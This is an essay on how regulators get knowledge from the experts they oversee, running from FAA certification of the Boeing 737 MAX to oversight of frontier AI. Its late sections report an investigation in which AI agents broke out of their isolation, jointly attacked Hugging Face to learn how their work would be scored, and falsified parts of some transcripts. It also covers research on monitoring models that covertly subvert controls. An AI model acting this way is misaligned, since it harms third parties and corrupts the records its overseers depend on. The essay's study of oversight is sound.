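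FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists. The House committee says senior managers sided with Boeing against technical staff over protection of the MAX's rudder cable. Dostert says about a dozen career safety engineers and managers shared the concern about the cable. The managers also overruled specialists on lightning protection for Boeing's 787. In a 2020 draft survey of FAA aviation-safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns.

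These findings point to a serious weakness, but they do not explain how MCAS passed certification, because the specialists did not know about the redesign and so raised no objections for managers to overrule. Managers did control the office's staffing and the decision to delegate the safety documents. After the second crash, according to Dostert, the Seattle office sent headquarters an analysis showing that the FAA should ground the aircraft, while the agency was publicly saying it lacked the data to do so. Dostert is a critic of those managers, and his account on this point is one side of a dispute.

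### Changes after the crashes

Before the crashes, Congress had been encouraging more delegation. A 2018 law, which came too late to affect the MAX's certification, told the FAA to delegate findings to authorised companies unless it could show a need to keep them. In December 2020 Congress changed course with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Among other things, the law requires the FAA to:

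- approve individual designees in manufacturers' organisations and assign its own safety advisers to communicate with them
- check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a safety-critical design feature before delegating work on it
- review whether it has enough technical staff
- appoint an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture and its ability to carry out delegated work

The law also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. Direct approval and named advisers restore part of the older relationship on paper, but FAA engineers need time to get to know the designees, and the agency was slow to begin. When the Senate committee's staff reported in December 2021, the FAA still had not completed the staffing review that was due in September.

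In February 2024, the expert panel reported that Boeing had made interference with its designees less likely by reorganising how they were managed, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. An engineer deciding whether to call the FAA would therefore still have had reason to fear retaliation. The panel also described a disconnect between senior management and other employees over safety culture.

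By then another MAX had been in an accident. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing's factory workers had opened the plug for a repair without making the required record, and the aircraft left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. This was a manufacturing failure, so it is weak evidence about whether designees can judge a design. It is better evidence about how the FAA supervised the factory. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, faulted the agency's enforcement and audits as well as Boeing's training and oversight.

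The FAA also took back some delegated powers over finished aircraft. In 2019 it stopped allowing Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAXs, and in 2022 it did the same for 787s. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue them again, in alternate weeks with the agency. The change gave inspectors more contact with the production line, but it did not affect who examines a new flight-control system.

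### Would closer contact have been enough?

Some of the Boeing engineers the FAA relied on knew about dangerous weaknesses in the MAX, but the agency never heard about them. Dostert's view is that the FAA failed because it had cut itself off from those engineers. This fits more of the evidence than the argument critics of delegation can make, that the MAX refutes the whole idea of regulating through trusted insiders. Designees expressed doubts to colleagues, which is the sort of talk Downer expected the FAA to pick up, but the new system gave them little reason or opportunity to repeat those doubts to an official. The technical review team wrote that extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is adequately engaged.

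The older system did not always work either. It let an FAA specialist hear about the missing crack stoppers on the 777, but under it the FAA had also certified the 767 whose thrust reverser deployed in flight. If every failure is taken as proof that contact was too weak, no accident could count against Downer's theory.

If an FAA engineer had telephoned the worried designee in the summer of 2016, the designee might have mentioned the faulty sensor readings and added that the test pilots were not concerned. To learn more, the engineer would have had to ask what had changed since the first version of MCAS and what a false reading would do at low speed. Collins asked Barish a similar kind of question when he asked whether LIGO's prototype had used power recycling. A fluent outsider could have asked the questions about MCAS, but only if somebody had mentioned the redesign.

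If the official had called Teal instead, the conversation might have made matters worse, because Teal could honestly have vouched for a system whose main weaknesses he did not know. An official who correctly judged him competent and sincere would have become more confident in MCAS without being better informed about it. Judging someone's character is useful only if that person also knows the relevant details, and an official needs some technical knowledge to find out whether they do.

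An official who has the knowledge and the information may still lack the power to act. A former FAA engineer told the Senate committee's staff that a fellow engineer had warned managers that the 787's lithium-ion battery could cause an uncontrolled fire without a fireproof enclosure. The FAA certified the aircraft without one. After battery fires grounded the 787, the agency required a steel containment box, as that engineer had originally proposed.

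## Can a regulator learn the truth from experts who profit from the answer?

Michael Teal did not know MCAS's main weaknesses, so he could have misled an official about the system only by accident. An engineer who does know a design's weaknesses may have a reason to play them down. Economists have shown that how much an official can learn from such an engineer through talk alone depends largely on how far apart their interests are.

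### Advice that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an expert who privately knows a figure and a decision-maker who has to act on it. The expert can lie without penalty, and the decision-maker knows which way the expert is biased. They showed that the expert will at best reveal which of several ranges the figure falls in, never its exact value.

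Suppose a product's safety is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants its rating to equal that number, and the developer wants the rating to be 0.1 higher. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual rating and the rating it wants.

The regulator can't simply ask the developer for the number. If it believed the answer, a developer whose product deserved 0.5 would say 0.6. If it took 0.1 off every answer, the developer would say 0.7. Each correction gives the developer a reason to exaggerate more.

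A rougher question works better because the only available lie would move the rating too far from the one the developer wants. Suppose the developer can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The regulator's best response is to choose the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose product deserves exactly 0.3 wants a rating of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it doesn't mind which it gets. One whose product deserves 0.2 wants 0.3, so it truthfully says "below 0.3", because 0.15 is much closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

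Wolitzky (2024) derives the rule behind these numbers in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, showing that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fill the scale exactly. A third range is impossible because the second and third would have to be at least 0.4 and 0.8 long, which together exceed the whole scale. The regulator's expected squared error with two ranges is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, with no advice. If the bias were only 0.01, the developer could credibly distinguish seven ranges, but with a bias of 0.25 or more it could convey nothing.

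The developer loses from this distrust too. Its expected loss is about 0.041, which is the regulator's loss plus the square of the bias. If it could bind itself to report honestly, its loss would be 0.01. A company with a modest bias therefore has a selfish reason to want someone who can check its claims.

The regulator could also let the developer choose the rating. Every rating would then be 0.1 too high, but the squared error would be only 0.01, a third of the error with advice. This supports using designees even when they are biased, because designees who make the decision themselves use everything they know. But the regulator has to know the bias is small. If it were 0.3, delegation would give a squared error of 0.09, which is worse than deciding with no advice. Boeing's bias was not fixed either, since the Southwest discount and the pressure on designees gave people new reasons to make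 the MAX sound simple. Squared error also treats a rating that is too high as no worse than one that is too low, which few people would accept for an airliner.

Many approvals are a yes or no decision. Wolitzky points out that if a company wants a yes whatever the truth is, the regulator learns nothing from what it says. A comparison can still be informative. In one of his examples, a seller knows the value of two goods and earns the same from selling either, so the seller can credibly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. By the same reasoning, a regulator might learn more by asking an engineer which of two backup systems they trust less than by asking whether the aircraft is safe. Wolitzky doubts that such answers are robust, though, because even a slight difference in profit between the two options could determine what the seller says.

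### Claims that a company can prove

These results assume that no one can check what the expert says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with one that Grossman and Milgrom began separately in 1981, in which people can withhold evidence but can't falsify it.

On the same scale from 0 to 1, suppose each developer can either prove its product's safety score or say nothing. If the regulator rated every silent developer at the average of 0.5, all those with higher scores would prove them. Only developers scoring below 0.5 would then stay silent, so the regulator would lower the silent rating to 0.25, and those above 0.25 would prove their scores too. This continues until only the developer of the worst product has nothing to gain from disclosure, so a sceptical regulator learns every product's score, however biased the developers are.

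This depends on the regulator knowing that the evidence exists. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't. A developer with a bad result can then stay silent and pass for one of them. The regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is about 0.41, so every developer with a result below that keeps quiet. If only one developer in ten had skipped the test, the estimate would fall to about 0.24. If the regulator makes the test compulsory, developers with bad results can no longer pass as untested.

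An official who has gained interactional expertise from years among the engineers knows what tests a competent team would have run, so she can notice when one is missing and ask for it. Collins did this when he asked Barish whether the prototype had used power recycling. Barish answered honestly, but Collins could not tell that from the conversation alone. To verify such an answer, a regulator needs access to the records, someone able to repeat the analysis, or both.

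An expert's advice can become less informative when the official has information of her own. Moreno de Barreda (2010) shows this in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, using a model in which the decision-maker's information is independent but imperfect. An expert who expects the official to rely partly on her own information has to exaggerate more to move her decision by the same amount. A better-informed official therefore shouldn't expect franker answers, though this is no reason for officials to stay ignorant.

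### Asking someone with the opposite interest

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a decision-maker who is not sophisticated enough to suspect that a silent party is hiding something. If rival parties want opposite decisions, one will have a reason to reveal whatever another leaves out. The decision-maker can then reach the right answer without an expert official's knowledge of what to ask for, provided that each rival can get the relevant evidence and the decision-maker understands it once it is revealed.

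Rival experts may help even when they can't prove their claims. If two experts both know the exact truth, the regulator can deter lying by threatening to respond to any disagreement with a decision both would hate. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders" and admits that it is not necessarily realistic. The threat stops working if honest experts sometimes see slightly different things, because disagreement no longer proves that anyone lied. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, finds that when advice must remain reliable despite such errors, the decision-maker again learns only the range in which the truth lies. Experts are most useful when their biases are small and point in opposite directions.

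Two employees of one manufacturer seldom meet that description, because they share an employer and often a bonus scheme. A competitor has the opposite interest but usually lacks the data. Spero was valuable to Collins because he knew LIGO from the inside and disagreed with its director.

In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2013), the political scientist Nolan McCarty models the regulation of an industry so complex that almost everyone who understands it works there. As the subject becomes more complex, the agency's decisions move closer to what the regulated firm wants, because the agency needs the firm's cooperation and has nobody else to ask for information. Legislators who foresee this may prefer a crude rule, or no regulation, to an expert agency that ends up serving the industry. The model suggests that public spending on independent expertise is worthwhile, but it does not show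 how much expertise would be enough.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking is an unusually good test of these ideas because banks predict something that outsiders can later observe. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under the older rules, a corporate loan generally needed the same capital however likely the borrower was to repay, which encouraged banks to choose riskier borrowers who paid more interest. Since 2007, the international agreement Basel II has let large banks calculate the requirement from their own models, so a bank that predicts fewer defaults needs less capital.

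In Germany, 45 of the 1,603 banks in a study by Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, chose the new system. They moved their loans across in stages, as supervisors approved one model after another. During those years the same bank had some loans for which its predictions affected its capital and others for which they did not, although it had to report a prediction for both. Behn and colleagues compared the predictions with what happened over the following year, from 2008 to 2012:

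| Loans at the 45 banks | Average predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction affected the bank's capital | 1.76% | 2.59% |
| Prediction did not yet affect it | 2.62% | 2.17% |

The banks' predictions were too optimistic where optimism saved them money and slightly too pessimistic where it didn't. The financial crisis can't explain the difference, because the same banks made both sets of predictions in the same years, and the difference persisted through the recovery.

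The two sets of borrowers might still have differed, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had borrowed from two banks under different rules. Both banks estimated the probability that the same company would default within a year, and the bank whose capital requirement depended on its estimate gave a figure 22 to 29 per cent lower. The bias was larger at banks that were short of capital and for loans where a small change in the estimate saved the most capital.

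The interest rates the banks charged suggest that they knew more than they reported. They charged an average of 8.8 per cent on the loans with the lower predicted default rate and 7.9 per cent on the others. If the required capital for the loans with the lower predicted rate had been based on actual defaults, it would have been about €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent, higher.

Supervisors had examined these models closely. A bank had to show that a model was suitable and had been used internally for at least three years, and then had to validate it every year. The approved models predicted too low a level of risk, but they were better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. An examiner who asked about that ability would have received a true and reassuring answer.

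An examiner would also have struggled to find a falsified number. Predictions for existing loans did not fall significantly when the loans moved to the new system. The bias was larger in loans made just after the reform than in those made just before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and one point in 2010. Behn and colleagues conclude that the reform changed the banks' incentives, which affected how well the models worked. They do not accuse the banks of outright fraud, and they say their results are consistent with either a naive supervisor or a captured one.

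They also doubt that more supervisors, or models supplied by the supervisor, would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those as well. Their data can't settle whether this is right. The supervisor did have the information that exposed the gap, because the predictions and defaults came from the German central bank's own loan register. The bias was smaller for borrowers who also had a rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's figure with it. These borrowers made up only 0.1 per cent of the sample, so this is weak evidence that an outside source helped.

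Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) report in a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, that greater distance between banks and their supervisors limits how far the banks can exploit their discretion. Downer would expect the opposite, since he thinks officials learn whom to trust by working closely with the people they regulate. The review's authors favour simpler rules, such as a leverage ratio, which sets a minimum level of capital relative to a bank's total assets, however safe those assets look. Such rules are easier to check, but they bring back some of the old incentive to choose riskier borrowers.

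### Medicines and the raw data

The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, checks more of the evidence itself. Companies that want approval generally have to submit data on each patient in their main trials, in a standard electronic format. The agency's statisticians rerun the company's analysis and try others, for instance to see whether the drug still shows a benefit if they count patients who dropped out as failures. Its European counterpart has mostly relied on the companies' analyses, and began a pilot for examining raw data only in 2022.

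In September 2000 a medical journal published results from a trial of the painkiller celecoxib in about 8,000 patients with arthritis. The results suggested that celecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems than two older drugs. The article covered only the first six months, but the trial had run longer and the agency had the rest of the data. Over the whole period, celecoxib had no significant advantage on the trial's main measure, ulcer complications. Like an official who relies on what a company chooses to say, doctors who read the journal did not have the later results, and they could not have inferred them from fluency in medicine or knowledge of the researchers' reputations.

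Re-analysis can raise a false alarm too. In 2010 an agency reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, examined patient records from a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and argued that the investigators had mishandled cases in ways that favoured the drug. The agency restricted the drug and required an independent team to judge the cases again. The team's results, published in 2013, were close to the original ones, and the agency lifted most of the restrictions. A disagreement about whom to trust had become one about particular patients' records, which other people could check.

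The agency's reviewers usually could not have invented the medicines they assess, but they can do the statistics as well as the company can. In the terms used for aviation, they have contributory expertise in the evidence and need only interactional expertise in the product. This works because a clinical trial can measure a drug's effect on patients even if nobody understands every step by which the drug acts. No such trial is possible for a system that must fail less than once in a billion hours. Even in medicine, reviewers can't tell from the statistics that a clinic made up its patients, so the agency also inspects a sample of trial sites.

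### Choosing between experts without being one

When nobody can rerun the analysis, a regulator is left with the problem that any layperson has when two experts disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use:

- the arguments the experts give, including how well each answers the other
- whether other experts agree
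- what people who assess expertise think of them, which includes their qualifications
- signs of interest or bias
- their past record

Goldman argues that a layperson can find some evidence about which expert knows more without fully following their arguments. One sign is that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps repeating the same claim. But a practised speaker can answer every objection and still be wrong. Agreement among many experts adds little evidence if they are only repeating what one of them said, and a layperson who relies on qualifications must still judge whether whoever awarded them is reliable.

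He has more confidence in track records, because a layperson can sometimes check a prediction that she could not have made herself. When an astronomer predicts an eclipse, anyone can look up on the day and see whether it happens. Predictions about the German loans can be checked in the same way, since a default is easy to see. This doesn't work for rare disasters, because an engineer who wrongly calls a system safe may go an entire career without an accident.

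Most of these tests would have favoured Teal. He was the chief project engineer, senior colleagues agreed with him, and he had a career's work behind him. On the test for bias, his job at Boeing would have raised a question, but nearly everyone else who understood the aircraft worked there too.

John Hardwig is more pessimistic about what laypeople can judge, but less troubled by it. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he argues that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as she has good reason to think someone else has it. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment. If every scientist insisted on checking everything personally, science would stop. Deferring to an expert can therefore be more rational than working things out badly for oneself.

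This supports Downer's view that a regulator that depends on engineers is not necessarily failing. But Hardwig's argument holds only if the expert is honest as well as knowledgeable. In a 1991 paper, he wrote that trusting someone's testimony also means trusting their character and their sense of the limits of their own knowledge. Neither is safe to assume when the expert's employer will gain from the answer. Physicists on a joint paper share the embarrassment if it turns out to be wrong, and a colleague elsewhere may repeat the experiment. A regulator has to create similar risks for a company's experts before Hardwig's reasoning applies to them.

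### Putting two experts in front of a judge

AI researchers have tested something close to Goldman's first kind of evidence. They want to know whether having two AI systems argue opposite sides could help a person supervise a system that knows more than the person does. Most of the experiments compare such debates with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong.

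Early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people hard questions about a story they had too little time to read properly, along with short written arguments for the right answer and for a wrong one. The arguments did not help them choose the right answer.

Longer exchanges worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue over several rounds about stories. The judges could not read the stories, but the debaters could show them genuine quotations. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

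*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges answered correctly 88 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for people who had neither the story nor any arguments. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, presumably because true claims are easier to argue persuasively. A tool again marked which quotations were really in the text. These experiments therefore combine rival experts with evidence that nobody can fake, much as Milgrom and Roberts's model does.

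The judges in both studies lacked information. Debate helps less when a judge has the information but can't interpret it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on reading, mathematics, programming and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. But debate clearly improved on the weak model answering alone only when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

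More recent research has tested debate on questions closer to real disputes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims that AI models debated. The judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single AI adviser. Sceptics, who began with a mistaken outlook, gained around 5 points, compared with around 15 for people with mainstream views.

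*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) examines how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. It rates models on a scale like the one used for chess players, on which a player 400 points behind would expect to score about 9 per cent. It estimates that an overseer at that disadvantage would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in a debate game, but only about 10 per cent of the time when looking for a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in code. These are simple games with known answers, and the percentages would not carry over to a regulator's work. The difference between them is still informative, because much of what inspectors do resembles looking for a hidden flaw with no opponent to point it out.

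In most of these experiments, the researchers made sure that somebody argued for the right answer, but at a certification meeting everyone who knows the design may want the same decision. In a technical dispute, a dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and tangled that an honest opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty step. This is much harder to do when the dispute is about a story that anyone can quote from.

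### Three routes to capture

Theories of regulatory capture drop the assumption, made so far, that the regulator wants to know the truth. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth a fortune to a few firms and cost each member of the public a few pence, so only the firms bother to campaign. Officials and politicians may respond to votes, money or future jobs.

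Capture can also happen without anyone wanting a reward, because an agency that gets nearly all its information from the industry may honestly reach the industry's conclusions. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, examined 90 American rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry supplied about four-fifths of the public comments. This share doesn't prove undue influence, since companies have the most to say about their own factories. But an official who reads the comments will learn much more about the cost of filters than about the health of people downwind.

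The third route is a shared outlook, which von Knebel divides into three mechanisms: officials come to see people in the industry as members of their own group, defer to them because of their high status, and grow loyal to those they know well. The contact that produces interactional expertise also creates the risk of all three. An official who learns to talk like an engineer may also learn which worries engineers consider naive. This influence is hard to measure because an official who has adopted the industry's view will say the same things as one who has correctly concluded that the industry is right.

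Von Knebel also cites a distinction drawn by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, while weak capture makes regulation less beneficial but still better than none. The distinction matters for an agency like the US medicines regulator, which funds a large part of its drug reviews with fees from companies. The fees give the industry influence over the agency's timetable, but they also fund the statisticians who catch the industry's mistakes.

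### Staff who change sides

People who move between an agency and its industry could cause capture by any of these routes, and researchers can follow their careers. Officials are suspected of going easy on firms that might hire them, but they may instead work harder, because firms want to hire people who have proved their skill.

*The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) supports the second view. The study traced 336 lawyers who had brought civil cases over misleading accounts for the American Securities and Exchange Commission. On the whole, those who later joined law firms that defend such cases had been tougher while at the Commission. Defence firms want lawyers who know how to win, so a lawyer who hopes to join one has reason to prosecute well.

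In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that those patents tended to be of lower quality. Examiners decide largely alone, and a generous decision is hard to tell from an honest one. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later worked for the industry became more favourable to it in their final year in office.

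These findings are compatible. Judges, opponents and future employers can see a lawyer's effort in court, so toughness builds a reputation. Leniency is safer for an official whose judgement nobody else can assess. An inspector who decides which engineers to believe based on private conversations and personal impressions is more like the patent examiner than the lawyer. Waiting periods before officials can take industry jobs reduce the temptation to be lenient, but they also deter the engineers an agency most needs to recruit, because most of their other career options are in the industry.

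## What expertise and access do the overseers of advanced AI have?

Like other regulators, governments that want to oversee advanced AI have to recruit from the industry they oversee, which in this case is a handful of companies. Governments have hired some of these companies' researchers, but most of these recruits work for institutes that test AI models and can't block their release. The European Commission, rather than any of these institutes, has the strongest legal powers over the models.

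### Three public bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's technology department. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It can pay them up to about £145,000 by adding an allowance to a civil service salary. That is generous for an official but a fraction of what a senior researcher can earn at a frontier developer. By the end of 2025 it had run evaluations, or structured tests, on more than 30 models. Some evaluations measured how much a model would help someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and others measured how easily users could get past its safeguards.

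The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards but does not regulate companies. It has a much smaller staff than the British institute, and federal rules cap most salaries at just under $200,000. It has sometimes turned to private companies for help. In February 2025, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it made Scale AI its first independent evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that governments would otherwise have to build their own costly testing facilities. Four months later, Meta, which develops advanced models, agreed to buy 49 per cent of Scale AI.

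The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, had about 125 staff in 2025. That total includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators, so it can't be compared directly with the British figure. The office has hired many of its technology specialists as contract staff on the EU's standard pay scales.

Some of the institutes' technical leaders know the developers very well. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei wrote a 2018 paper at OpenAI that proposed supervising AI through debate. Irving became chief scientist of the British institute, Christiano became head of AI safety at the American one, and Amodei runs Anthropic. Downer would see an advantage in these ties, because people who have worked together know whose judgement to trust. A student of regulatory capture would worry that they also share an outlook.

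The three bodies differ more in their powers than in their staff:

| Body | What it can test | What a developer must hand over | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers choose to share, sometimes before release, and models anyone can use | Nothing | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The same | Nothing | No |
| EU AI Office, for the Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market | Documents, information and access to the model | Not in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

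The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It normally starts by requesting documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its software interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or gives misleading information faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

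These powers make it harder for a developer to stay silent about a bad result, but an official still has to know which document to ask for. Unlike aircraft certification, the Act doesn't require a developer to get a certificate before release. Its duties mostly apply to models that a company puts on the market, so they may not cover a research model used only inside the company.

### Private go-betweens

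For years AI companies mostly assessed themselves. At a 2024 workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". She wanted legal protection for outsiders who test models, and a supply of evaluators that includes lawyers and auditors as well as AI specialists.

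METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has become one of the most prominent of these outsiders. METR's *Featured Research* lists at least six pieces of work done in partnership with developers between October 2025 and August 2026. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access to the models. In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, published in October 2025, METR also drew on unpublished evidence from internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

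METR can have such access and still disagree with the company. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from AI that automates AI research and found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the wording and coarseness of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Contacts at Anthropic could have told METR that the survey existed, but finding its faults took people who had done similar research.

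Apollo Research, a second evaluator, specialises in testing whether models covertly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders learn too little by testing only the finished model shortly before its release. A model can do serious harm while the company is still using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. A finished model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

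Governments have cautiously begun to include outside assessors in AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, and report serious incidents to the state. It does not require an audit, but Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to independent assessment of their safety controls.

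An auditor's independence depends a good deal on who appoints it. Under the FAA's older system, manufacturers paid the designees, but the agency's own engineers vetted each one. No public body has a comparable role under the White House accord. The syndicated NDTV report *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

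### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 produced an unusually full public record of what outsiders can learn inside a frontier developer. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) on cybersecurity exercises. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but hundreds of them worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

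OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. It gave them two days on site at the end of July and, after they raised questions about the data, invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and received a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI also gave them roughly $400,000 in free use of its models to analyse the material.

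METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to find out how an automated program would score their work, more than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an inspector who examined only products headed for release might never have seen it.

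The return visits improved the evidence. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they probably over-represented agents that had taken part in it. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that this set covered a little over 90 per cent of the board's activity. They also learned on the third visit that a term used throughout the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent.

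OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover. It set the dates and left out earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to its own systems, its internal inquiry and its plans to prevent a repetition. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents had done but could not judge whether the company had responded adequately. A regulator deciding whether to let OpenAI continue would need to know both.

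The investigators also could not be certain of their records, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications and no sign of more ambitious ones, but they could not rule those out.

They also could not read most of the material. To get through 1,300 transcripts in six days, each of the three would have had to read about 72 a day, and many transcripts were as long as several long novels. They left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These copies produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The copies also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading,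 and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but were not confident they would have detected it.

OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from the public version. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty excerpts and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. According to METR, OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the text points out. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR takes no fee, but it depends on the developers for future invitations, much as a designee at Boeing depended on the manufacturer for a salary.

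### What became of the pledges

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its staff, systems and records. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised "employee-like access" too. By the end of November both companies had let evaluators in, on quite different terms. The main arrangements were:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
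|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems roughly as open as they are to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed models, periods and questions about whether models subvert controls |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it considers a security risk, intellectual property or technically infeasible to share |
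| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to speak to METR as they would to colleagues | Employees OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise, though with only one evaluator. The terms also improved during the negotiations. According to NDTV, Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and Anthropic had then become more open. The access has already produced findings that matter outside the company, as METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research prompted calls for new regulation.

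Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for that work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

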